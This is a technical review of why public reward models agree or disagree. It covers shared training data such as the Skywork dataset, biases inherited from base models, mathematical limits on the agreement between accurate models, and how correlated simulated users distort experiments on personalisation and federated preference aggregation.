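Reward models normally score whole paragraphs rather than one-word answers. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for disagreements over more ordinary answers. They took 1,000 prompts from six standard tests, had a language model rewrite them, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models, which gives 10,000 possible pairs of answers to the same prompt.

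Ten public reward models scored all the answers. The team rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, and then searched for the pairs on which two models, A and B, differed most. The discrepancy for answers a₁ and a₂ is:

D = | [s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)] |

If model A gives a₁ a lead of 0.6 and model B gives a₂ a lead of 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9. The team kept the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairs of models, 450 in total, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which answer was better in each case.

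Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from 2024, agreed with the judge in 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the trained reward model that leads RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%. When two models prefer different answers, the judge can agree with only one of them. The ten models' rates average 49.9%, as they would if nearly every case were such a dispute. The RewardBench 2 leader lost most of its sharpest disputes with other models, but these make up a tiny fraction of the comparisons, so its low rate doesn't mean that it is wrong three times out of four in ordinary use.

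The rescaling also affects which cases the search finds. It uses each model's highest and lowest scores, so a single outlier can compress all of a model's other scores into a narrow range. The search then mostly finds pairs that the other model scores far apart.

Many of these disputes seem to involve one reward model making a mistake rather than a difference in taste. On a sample of 200 pairs, three language model judges from different companies agreed with one another about 95% of the time, and each matched the majority vote of three human researchers on 92.5% to 94.5% of pairs. The judges would probably have disagreed more if the pairs mainly divided people by taste. Training a reward model on 4,500 of the judge's verdicts also raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8 to 59.9, although its scores fell in two of the six domains.

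Some disagreements between a reward model and a judge may reflect reasonable differences in preference. For example, one prompt asks what happens if a single lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers say that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, and the longer one also explains how a Disney film spread it. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and the judge preferred the longer one. Luo and colleagues treat this as a bias towards short answers, but a reader in a hurry might well agree with the Skywork model. A majority vote of three researchers also hides any case where one of them was outvoted.

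### Why the same models can agree and disagree

Public reward models agree on most pairs where one answer is plainly better. If two models each get over 90% of RewardBench's pairs right, they agree on more than 80% of them. They agree less when no answer is wrong, as with the items on EloEverything, or when the answers look unlike their training data. A search for the largest discrepancies is almost certain to find strong disagreement, because it selects for it.

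Reward model scores also match people's ratings less closely when people disagree with one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the scores of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a leading reward model, with people's ratings of 500 items. The correlation was 0.25 on the full set and 0.11 on the 65% of items with the most disagreement. For an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was higher but also fell, from 0.43 to 0.27, so part of the drop probably arises because those ratings are harder to predict.

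A high agreement rate on a standard test is therefore weak evidence of how a panel of simulated users will behave on contested pairs, as is a low rate on odd one-word answers for everyday requests. A researcher using simulated users in an experiment has to measure agreement on that experiment's own prompts and answers.

### Shared data and shared ancestors

Much of the agreement comes from shared training data. The clearest example is the dataset of about 82,000 pairs that *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) assembled from public sources. People labelled only 17% of the pairs, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and ArmoRM labelled the other 73%. For most of ArmoRM's share, a Llama model wrote five answers to a prompt, and the answers ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected ones. A model trained on this dataset therefore learns largely to imitate ArmoRM.

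Many other developers then used the dataset. The table traces some of the models in the studies above.

| Models | Base models | Where the training choices came from |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | Mostly ArmoRM, with some from people and GPT-4 |
| URM | Llama 3.1 | The Skywork dataset |
| GRM | Gemma 2, Llama 3 family | About 632,000 pairs from public datasets, then the Skywork dataset |
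| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Llama 3 family, Qwen3 | 26 million pairs, starting from a revised Skywork dataset |

Seven of the ten models in the one-word study come from Skywork or from teams that used its dataset, and an eighth is ArmoRM itself, so a panel of these ten has far fewer than ten independent sources.

The second-generation Skywork models depend less on ArmoRM because people and language models checked the starting data and labelled many new pairs. But when Liu and colleagues (2025) expanded the dataset to tens of millions of pairs, they kept any existing label that matched a confident prediction from their best reward model, without checking it again. Pairs that fit the earlier model's preferences therefore entered the next model's training data with less checking. Skywork has not released the final dataset, as Zhilin Wang (2025) notes in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are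 Dead*, so outsiders can't trace the labels further.

Unrelated datasets can also be similar because the same language models labeled them. Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an older public collection of about 700,000 pairs in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels. Two developers who use GPT-4's labels could train their reward models to favor the same kinds of answers, even if their datasets contain different prompts and answers.

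Some developers skip most of the training by starting from an existing reward model. The new model starts with the existing model's scores, which change only as a result of training on new data. This helps explain why the top models on the original RewardBench were so closely related. The shared base model that Liu and colleagues cite is their own earlier reward model.

### Biases that the models share

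Reward models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader, on questions with known answers. Three are second-generation Skywork models that share a training procedure, one is from Ai2, and one is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

All five reward models penalised hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. A mixture of these models is therefore unlikely to reward honest expressions of doubt.

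The models also tended to agree with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The three Skywork models ranged from 24% to 43%, so a shared training procedure reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

Length affected the models in opposite directions. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. Padding a correct answer made the older DeBERTa model more likely to choose it over an incorrect one, but made several newer models less likely to do so. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. This fits the results of the search for disagreements, where all three second-generation Skywork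 models finished in the bottom four and some models wrongly favoured short answers.

The remaining shared bias is towards particular writing styles. The team measured how typical each answer was of one language model compared with the others, and found that rewards rose or fell with this measure. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Malik and colleagues similarly found that reward models rank their own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for training data. If all the answers in an experiment come from a few language models, some of the apparent differences in taste may therefore be preferences for the styles of familiar language models.

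### How a base model shapes preferences

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The team tested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question, using word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "family".

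When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

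The difference was already present in the language models before any reward training. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues calculated a score for each word from its probability p under Gemma and q under Llama:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The second factor is positive when Llama is more likely than Gemma to give the word as its answer. The first factor keeps out words that neither model would use, whose tiny probabilities could otherwise produce huge scores. The score can be read as an implicit reward function that would push Gemma towards behaving like Llama. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models.

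The team then trained its own reward models, one from a small Llama and one from a small Gemma, with the same 77,000 Skywork pairs and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed only during the first third of training. With a different dataset, around 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap. A model built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. The two GRM models still differed after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

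This is much stronger evidence than the earlier correlations because only the base model varied. It concerns a narrow set of one-word answers, but the base model matters beyond them too. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also held the training data fixed and found that changing the base model substantially changed benchmark performance.

### People's tastes or accidents of training

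Two reward models would differ because people differ only if they had learned from people with different tastes. Little in their training history suggests that they did. Most of the models in the one-word study learned from the Skywork dataset, which combines labels from people, GPT-4 and ArmoRM without separating one person's choices from another's.

The difference between Llama and Gemma supports the same conclusion. It is largest before a model has seen any preference data and shrinks as the model learns from more choices. If it came from the tastes of the people who made those choices, it should grow during training. A panel's mix of Llama-based and Gemma-based models doesn't reflect how common each preference is, even though people wrote the base models' training text and differ in how much they value freedom and love.

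Other differences have even less to do with taste. Wang tested Skywork models on questions that end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the answer five times. Removing the instruction and the repeated letters doesn't change the right answer, but it lowered four models' accuracy by about 5 points and an experimental second-generation model's by 13.6. The test had only 154 questions, but a drop that large suggests the experimental model had learned to rely on the format.

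Chance may add further variation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, with the same frozen base model, and changed only the final scoring layer. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer averaged more than 4, so the scores typically differed from their average by about 2 points. Some of that variation may come from differences in the models' overall score levels, which are arbitrary and don't affect which answer a model prefers. The ten models' agreement rates would show how much the variation affects their preferences.

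An accidental difference between reward models can still be useful if it resembles a difference between people. A model that learned to prefer short answers because its developers overcorrected can stand in for an impatient reader in a test of whether a method can detect a preference for brevity. But the model may have other tendencies that such a reader lacks. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, the RewardBench 2 leader also penalised hedging and accepted 31% of users' wrong suggestions. A personalisation method could learn to infer these tendencies from one another, although real readers who like short answers may share none of the others.

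## Why higher-ranked reward models agree more

A leaderboard tests every reward model on the same pairs of answers, with the same answer in each pair marked as right. Two models that get nearly all the pairs right must agree on most of them, even if the models have nothing else in common. Anyone who picks simulated users from the top of a leaderboard is therefore picking models that agree with each other, at least on pairs like those in the benchmark.

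### The least that two accurate models can agree

Suppose two models each get 95 of 100 pairs right. They prefer different answers only where exactly one of them is wrong. Each is wrong five times, so there are at most ten such pairs, and the models agree on at least 90. If each gets only 75 right, there can be 50 such pairs, and the models may agree on as few as 50. For two models with accuracies a and b:

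agreement rate ≥ a + b − 1

Agreement is this low only if the models never make the same mistake. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the pairs. The first term is the share both models get right, and the second is the share both get wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula to measure how similar two models are.

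| Accuracy of both models | Minimum agreement | Agreement if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30% | 54.5% |
| 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 85% | 70% | 74.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.5% |

The maximum agreement between two models also depends on their accuracies: it is 1 minus the difference between them. A model with 95% accuracy and one with 75% agree on at most 80% of pairs, because the better model is right on at least 20 pairs in 100 that the other gets wrong.

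These limits are tight for the models at the top of the original RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.0, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, and a second-generation Skywork model scores 96.4. The two models must therefore agree on at least 91.4% of the benchmark when its sections are weighted as in the final score.

The minimum agreement between two reward models is lower on a harder test because their scores are lower. On RewardBench 2, the current leader and INF-ORM score 96.7 and 96.4 in the Safety domain, so they must pick the same answer for at least 93% of the prompts. In precise instruction following, they score 66.3 and 41.9, so the minimum is 8%.

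### The same limit for scores

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. A similar limit applies to the scores themselves. If the scores of models X and Y have correlations a and b with a common target, such as the average rating of many people, then:

corr(X, Y) ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

To see why, rescale the target T and both models' scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each model's score then splits into a part that follows the target and a leftover part, E or F, that is uncorrelated with it:

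X = aT + √(1 − a²) · E
Y = bT + √(1 − b²) · F

Multiplying the two lines and averaging over all answers gives:

corr(X, Y) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · corr(E, F)

The correlation between the leftovers can't be lower than −1, and putting in −1 gives the limit.

If two models each correlate with the target at 0.9, they correlate with each other at 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 or more. If each correlates with the target at 0.7, the minimum is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the two models may be uncorrelated. If the parts of their scores that the target doesn't explain are uncorrelated, the models correlate at 0.81 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

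The two formulas give the same minimum agreement when the scores and the target are jointly normal. In that case, a correlation of 0.7 with the target means ordering about 75% of pairs correctly, and a correlation of 0.9 means about 86%.

Ten models can't disagree as much, on average, as two can. Two models' leftovers, the parts of their scores that don't correlate with the target, can be exact opposites, but a third model's leftover can't be the opposite of both. Among n models, the average correlation between leftovers is at least −1/(n − 1), which is −1/9 for ten. If ten models each correlate with the target at 0.7, their average correlation with one another must therefore be at least 0.43. If each correlates with the target at 0.9, the minimum average is 0.79.

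### Why contested pairs are free

Both limits hold only for the pairs and the target used to measure the accuracies or correlations. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy relative to a particular set of prompts and mix of answer pairs. It warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy in training faces different prompts or writes different kinds of answers.

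The same applies to contested pairs, which RewardBench 2 mostly avoids. Suppose a user compares 100 pairs of answers, of which 70 resemble the benchmark's and 30 are contested. Two models that are each 95% accurate on the 70 must agree on at least 63 of them. They could agree on all or none of the other 30, so their overall agreement could be anywhere from 63% to 100%.

Even the Ties domain doesn't determine how a model should rank equally correct answers, because small differences between their scores aren't penalized. Two models could both get full marks while ranking the colors of the rainbow in opposite orders.

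PersonalLLM depends on this freedom to disagree. Zollo and colleagues accept that reward models may largely agree on the good-versus-bad pairs typical of their training data, but hypothesise that the models differ in which of several good answers they prefer. A high rank is compatible with that hypothesis but is not evidence for it. Shared training data and biases can make models agree on contested pairs even though a high rank does not require it.

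### The missing study of rank and agreement

No published study seems to test directly whether public reward models agree more as their rank rises. The closest is a comparison of one-word answers by Christian and colleagues, who found that closeness in rank was the best predictor of how similarly two models ordered the words. They measured closeness as 1 / (1 + difference in rank), which doesn't distinguish high-ranked pairs from low-ranked ones. The models ranked second and third get 0.5, as do those ranked 19th and 20th. Closeness in rank and a shared base model together explained 80% of the variation in the correlations between models' word orderings, and nearly all of that came from rank.

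Christian and colleagues find this result unsurprising because the leaderboard measures how well all the models match the same objective. But their reasoning predicts a different pattern, with two high-ranked models agreeing strongly and two low-ranked models agreeing less, because low-ranked models can fail in different ways. Their measure doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the result can't confirm the prediction.

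The data for a more direct test exist, since the item-by-item results of 188 models on RewardBench 2 are public. On the benchmark's own items, however, the best models would agree more as a matter of arithmetic. An informative test would use contested pairs, or would count only the agreement that accuracy doesn't explain. One measure of that kind, which Goel and colleagues build on, is error consistency:

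error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the figure in the table above for models with independent mistakes. Error consistency is 0 for two models whose mistakes are independent and 1 for two models that always agree. It is 0.68 for two models with 95% accuracy that agree on 97% of pairs, and also for two models with 75% accuracy that agree on 88% of pairs.

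### Shared mistakes in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to an exam question when both are wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the paper compares 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

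More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In the HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to about 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a stricter measure, a version of error consistency that counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. They divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests. Many reward models, including INF-ORM and the first Skywork models,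 start from instruction-tuned models.

Some of these shared errors may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may pick the same nearly correct ones. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will also share the "error" of rejecting it.

This evidence applies to reward models only by analogy. An exam question has several wrong answers, but a pair of responses has only one, so two reward models that are both wrong about a pair always agree. How often they are wrong on the same pairs is an open question.

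*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated judges' errors are on RewardBench, though its judges were general-purpose language models. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 of the benchmark's answer pairs. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.44, where 0 means the errors are unrelated. All nine judges also tended to favour whichever answer came first, which may account for part of the correlation. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't have that bias.

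Picking judges for accuracy seems to have made their errors more alike. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The published figures imply that this average rose to about 0.44 when Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family. But that selection removed only two judges, and one was Llama 4 Scout, whose errors added the most variety to the panel.

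Exam questions and RewardBench pairs have right answers, so none of these results shows what happens on contested pairs. Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to that case because its ratings are matters of judgment. Twenty language models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the team rated some of the matches by hand. The team then subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and compared these differences across models. For models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65, and it was higher for accurate models. But because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings, an unusual human rating shifts both differences in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if the models have little in common.

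### Taste and noise

Noise can lower the correlation between reward models as easily as differences in taste can. If good models agree too much, choosing models that correlate weakly therefore won't necessarily give a researcher models with different preferences.

Suppose a person's reward for an answer is the sum of two parts. One part, Q, is quality, which everyone values equally. The other, T, is personal taste, which is unrelated to quality and to anyone else's taste:

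reward of person i = Q + Tᵢ

Suppose Q has a variance of 0.6 across answers and each person's T has a variance of 0.4. The correlation between two people is the variance they share divided by the total, which is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6.

Now take some reward models that measure the same quality but add noise, N, that has nothing to do with anyone's taste:

reward of model j = Q + Nⱼ

If the noise has a variance of 0.4, two-thirds of the variance of quality, two models also correlate at 0.6. A researcher who compared only these correlations would conclude that the models differ from one another exactly as people do, even though none of the models represents any person's preferences.

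| Reward function | Correlation with another of its kind | Correlation with a given person |
|---|---|---|
| Quality plus noise | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Quality alone | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| A faithful copy of that person | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Scores that reflect only quality match each person's preferences better than the same scores with noise added. Adding noise to a panel of reward models makes the panel look more diverse, but it also makes every model in it a worse stand-in for every user.

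A ranking by quality can't distinguish taste from noise either. The faithful copy and the noisy model both correlate with Q at 0.77, so they would rank the same.

The same statistical model shows why agreement tends to rise with rank. If developers reduce the noise variance from 0.4 to 0.1, a reward model's correlation with quality rises from 0.77 to 0.93, and the correlation between two such reward models rises from 0.6 to 0.86. Their scores track quality more closely but still don't reflect individual taste, so the reward models now agree with each other much more than people do.

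This simplified model overstates how much a benchmark of consensus pairs penalises taste, because real tastes matter most on contested pairs and hardly at all when one answer is clearly wrong.

Training produces this kind of noise even when developers change only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same language model five times with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

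Raising or lowering all of a model's scores by the same amount doesn't change which answer scores highest, so these disagreements don't come from differences in overall score level, as some of the variation in raw scores in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* does. They also don't reflect different preferences, because all the models for a task were trained on the same choices.

Retraining a reward model with a new seed can reveal this noise, since a preference that disappears was an accident of the first training run. Scoring the same input again with the same model won't reveal it, because the noise is fixed in the weights and the score doesn't change. A preference that survives retraining may still come from the base model or the dataset and match no real person's taste.

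### Matching real users

The simulated users in a panel should correlate with one another as strongly as real users do, and each should also match a real user. The first condition is hard to check because most preference datasets don't record who made each choice. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that most practical learning methods can't use anonymous choices, no matter how many there are, to estimate how widely rewards vary between people.

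They also show that two choices by the same person can be enough to detect how much people differ. Take the earlier example of 100 divided raters, 60 of whom choose answer A 95% of the time and 40 only 5% of the time. Single votes can't distinguish this group from a uniform group whose members all choose A 59% of the time. But if each rater chooses twice, 54% of the divided group pick A both times, compared with 35% of the uniform group. The size of this excess measures how much the raters differ.

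Kohli's comparison suggests that the errors of human annotators are less correlated than those of language models. But the human figures come from labels drawn at random from a pool of 100 for each question, as if the annotators were interchangeable. Like anonymous data, they can't show whether any one annotator had a consistent outlook.

The raw rate at which two people agree would also be the wrong target for a panel of reward models. Two people with identical tastes who each pick their preferred answer 80% of the time agree on only 68% of pairs. A reward model ranks the same pair the same way every time, so a panel built to agree on 68% of pairs would need members with different preferences, even though the two people's preferences are identical. There seems to be no published estimate, corrected for this inconsistency, of how strongly real users' rewards for an assistant's answers correlate.

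For the second condition, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a test that researchers could adapt to public models. The test fits a reward function to some of each user's choices and checks how well it predicts that user's other choices. It then compares this result with the predictions of a function fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. If the user's own function does no better, it has captured nothing specific to that user.

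A researcher could apply this to public reward models by assigning each person the model that best fits some of their choices, then testing it on the rest. With ten models to choose from, one will usually fit the first set well by luck. If the models differ only by noise, the chosen model should fit the second set no better than the others. A faithful copy of the person's preferences would still fit better. In the example above, it would correlate with that person at 1.0 and with everyone else at 0.6.

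## What correlated simulated users do to alignment experiments

*PRISM-X* (2026) notes that researchers usually test personalisation methods on simulated users rather than real ones. If the simulated users are too alike, personalisation brings little benefit in the experiment, even if it would help real users a lot. It also becomes harder to compare ways of serving everyone with a single policy, and mistakes that all the simulated users share can go unnoticed.

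### The value of knowing the user

Barreto and colleagues describe personalisation as a guessing game. A player picks one of two answers, and then a randomly chosen user either prefers that answer or doesn't. Let z be the chance that a particular user prefers the first answer, and let E denote the average over all users. The player's best strategy is to pick the more popular answer, which pleases the user with probability

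max(E z, 1 − E z)

If the player learns who the user is before choosing, the best strategy is to pick that user's favourite, and the probability becomes

E max(z, 1 − z)

This is never smaller than the first figure. The difference between the two is the most that any personalisation method can add on that pair of answers. For users who always make the same choice, so that z is 0 or 1, the figures are:

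| How users divide | User unknown | User known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On each pair, the gain from knowing the user equals the share of users in the minority. Suppose real users would divide evenly on 30 of 100 pairs and agree on the other 70. The average gain is then 0.15 per pair. If a panel of simulated users divides evenly on only ten of those 30 pairs and agrees on the other 90, the average gain is 0.05. A perfect personalisation method would then seem to provide a third of its real benefit, and an imperfect one might not seem to help at all.

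Correlated simulated users could even make an experiment favor the wrong method. Barreto and colleagues' analysis implies that when all users agree, a reward model that distinguishes between them has no advantage and may need more training data to reach the same accuracy. In their tests with simulated users, making preferences more alike raised the ordinary reward model's accuracy but barely changed that of their own method, so the gap narrowed.

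Experiments can also err in the other direction by selecting for disagreement. When the same team used eight reward models as users, they kept only pairs with at least three dissenters. The gain from knowing the user is between 0.375 and 0.5 on those pairs, and at most 0.25 on the pairs they discarded. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes a more extreme case, the P-SOUPS dataset, whose makers deliberately gave users opposing preferences, so that users disagree on nearly every pair. The paper concludes that the benefit of personalisation depends heavily on the dataset and is sometimes negligible.

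Real people's inconsistency also reduces the gain. Suppose users are evenly divided over a pair of responses and each picks their own favourite 90% of the time. Knowing which response a user favours then raises the chance of pleasing them from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would be if they were perfectly consistent. *When Personalization Meets Reality* suggests that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. Simulated users who always pick their favourite therefore make personalisation look somewhat more valuable than it is.

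### How many different users a panel contains

A panel of ten similar reward models contains fewer than ten different users. One way to count them is to draw two models at random, allowing the same model twice, and square the correlation between their rewards. If N models are unrelated, this squared correlation averages 1/N, because it is 1 when the same model comes up twice and 0 otherwise. Its inverse is N, the number of models. If every two models instead have correlation c, the inverse is:

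effective number of users = N / (1 + (N − 1)c²)

A similar formula, without the square, gives the effective number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

For ten models, the two formulas give:

| Correlation | Effective users | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The formulas measure different things. Judges all try to estimate the same quantity, so for them c is the correlation between their errors, and the result is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. Users have no common right answer to estimate, so for them c is the correlation between the rewards themselves, and the result measures how many different sets of preferences the panel covers.

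Kohli applied the judges' formula to nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and found they were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Nine users whose rewards correlated at 0.39 would count as about four, not 2.18, so applying the judges' formula to users makes a panel look less varied than it is.

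Adding more models of the same kind soon helps very little. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models count as 3.1 users and a hundred count as 3.9. The limit is 1/c², where c is the correlation, so no number of these models can count as more than 4 users. Mixing models doesn't remove this limit, and a thousand weighted mixtures of ten reward models, like the users in PersonalLLM, can't count as more than ten users.

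The effective number of users may be very low for public reward models. The ten models that ranked thousands of Wikipedia items had an average Kendall's tau of 0.55, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 if the scores are jointly normal. Ten models with that correlation count as 1.6 users. But many of those items were poor answers to the question, and the models may disagree more on contested pairs.

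The formula also counts two users with exactly opposite tastes as one, even though they disagree as much as two users can. Their correlation is −1, so either user's rewards determine the other's. The formula works best for panels whose members correlate positively, as those ten models all did.

### When rules for combining users look the same

Some methods train a single policy for everyone, so they need a rule for combining the users' rewards into one number. The simplest rule averages them. Another takes the reward of the worst-off user. An adaptive rule gives more weight to users whom the policy has served badly so far.

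Suppose three users score two answers, A and B, and the adaptive rule currently gives them weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Panel | Answer | Users' rewards | Average | Worst-off | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different users | A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Different users | B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Similar users | A | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
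| Similar users | B | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average favours A and the other two rules favour B when the users are different, but all three favour A when the users are similar. More generally, if the users' rewards for each answer differ by at most 0.1, so do the three rules' scores for it. The rules can then disagree only about answers that are nearly tied.

Two studies of federated training show how correlation between simulated users can affect an experiment. In federated training, each group scores the policy's answers on its own computers and sends only the rewards to a central server. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treated countries as the users. The policy, the small language model Gemma 2 2B, read questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and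 predicted what share of people would choose each option. A second network, PluralLLM, predicted each country's shares from a few of its past answers. The closer the two predictions were, the higher the country's reward.

The team measured fairness with an index that equals 1 when every country gives the same reward:

fairness index = average over questions of 1 / (1 + V²)

V is the standard deviation of the countries' rewards divided by their mean. The team tried the three rules above, and a fourth that takes the best-off country's reward, with cosine similarity as the reward. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists of numbers are. All four rules ended with a fairness index of 0.99, an average Wasserstein distance of 0.05 from the countries' predicted answers, and a distance of 0.06 for the worst-served country.

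The adaptive rule had little chance to differ from a plain average, because it switches to one whenever the fairness index is at least 0.9. The index meets that threshold as long as the standard deviation of the countries' rewards is no more than a third of their mean. The policy already scored 0.97 on the cosine version of the index before reinforcement learning, so the adaptive rule was probably averaging throughout. Its published scores with this reward match those of the plain average almost exactly. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy all groups at once.

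The rules differed more when the policy had to rank the options. With a reward that gives extra credit for placing the most popular options correctly, the mean score across countries was 0.61 under the adaptive rule and 0.58 under the plain average. But the lowest country score was 0.45 under the adaptive rule, compared with 0.47 under the plain average.

The follow-up study, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), raised the threshold to 0.99 and added two more policies and an American survey. The table gives its results for predicting shares on the international survey, where 1 is a perfect match. Each cell shows the average across countries, then the figure for the worst-served country.

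| Policy | Average rule | Worst-off rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |

For the two larger policies, the average and worst-off rules produced nearly identical results despite their opposite aims. The worst-off rule even served the worst-off country slightly less well than the average rule did. The adaptive rule led by two to four points. For Qwen3, the average rule did much worse than the others, but it also left the policy no better than before reinforcement learning, so that training run may have failed.

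The study's headline result, a 28% improvement for the worst-served group over plain averaging, comes from Gemma's ranking task on the international survey, where that group's score rose from 0.359 to 0.461. On the American survey, the same policy and task gave 0.309 for the average rule, 0.312 for the worst-off rule and 0.315 for the adaptive rule.

The adaptive weights help explain why small differences between groups matter so little. A group whose past rewards average 0.1 less than another's gets 2.7 times the other's weight. If the difference is only 0.01, the group gets 1.1 times the weight, so the rule is close to a plain average.

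The fairness index separated the rules more clearly. On the international survey, it was about 0.97 for the average rule and above 0.999 for the other two. On a typical question, this corresponds to a spread between countries of about 18% under the average rule and 2% or 3% under the others. Under the average rule, different countries may have done badly on different questions, which their overall scores would not show.

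Some of the similarity between countries may also come from PluralLLM, because a single network predicted every country's answers. The team used these predictions both to train the policies and to evaluate them. A small gap between rules here is therefore weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter. A stronger test would use people's actual answers and report results separately for questions on which groups' preferences differ.

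### What adding correlated rewards does to training

A policy that serves several users often maximises a weighted sum of their rewards, so anything the rewards have in common is counted once per reward. In the earlier example of shared quality and separate tastes, quality makes up 60% of the variance of each reward. In the sum of ten such rewards, it makes up 94%, because quality is multiplied by ten while the separate tastes partly cancel out.

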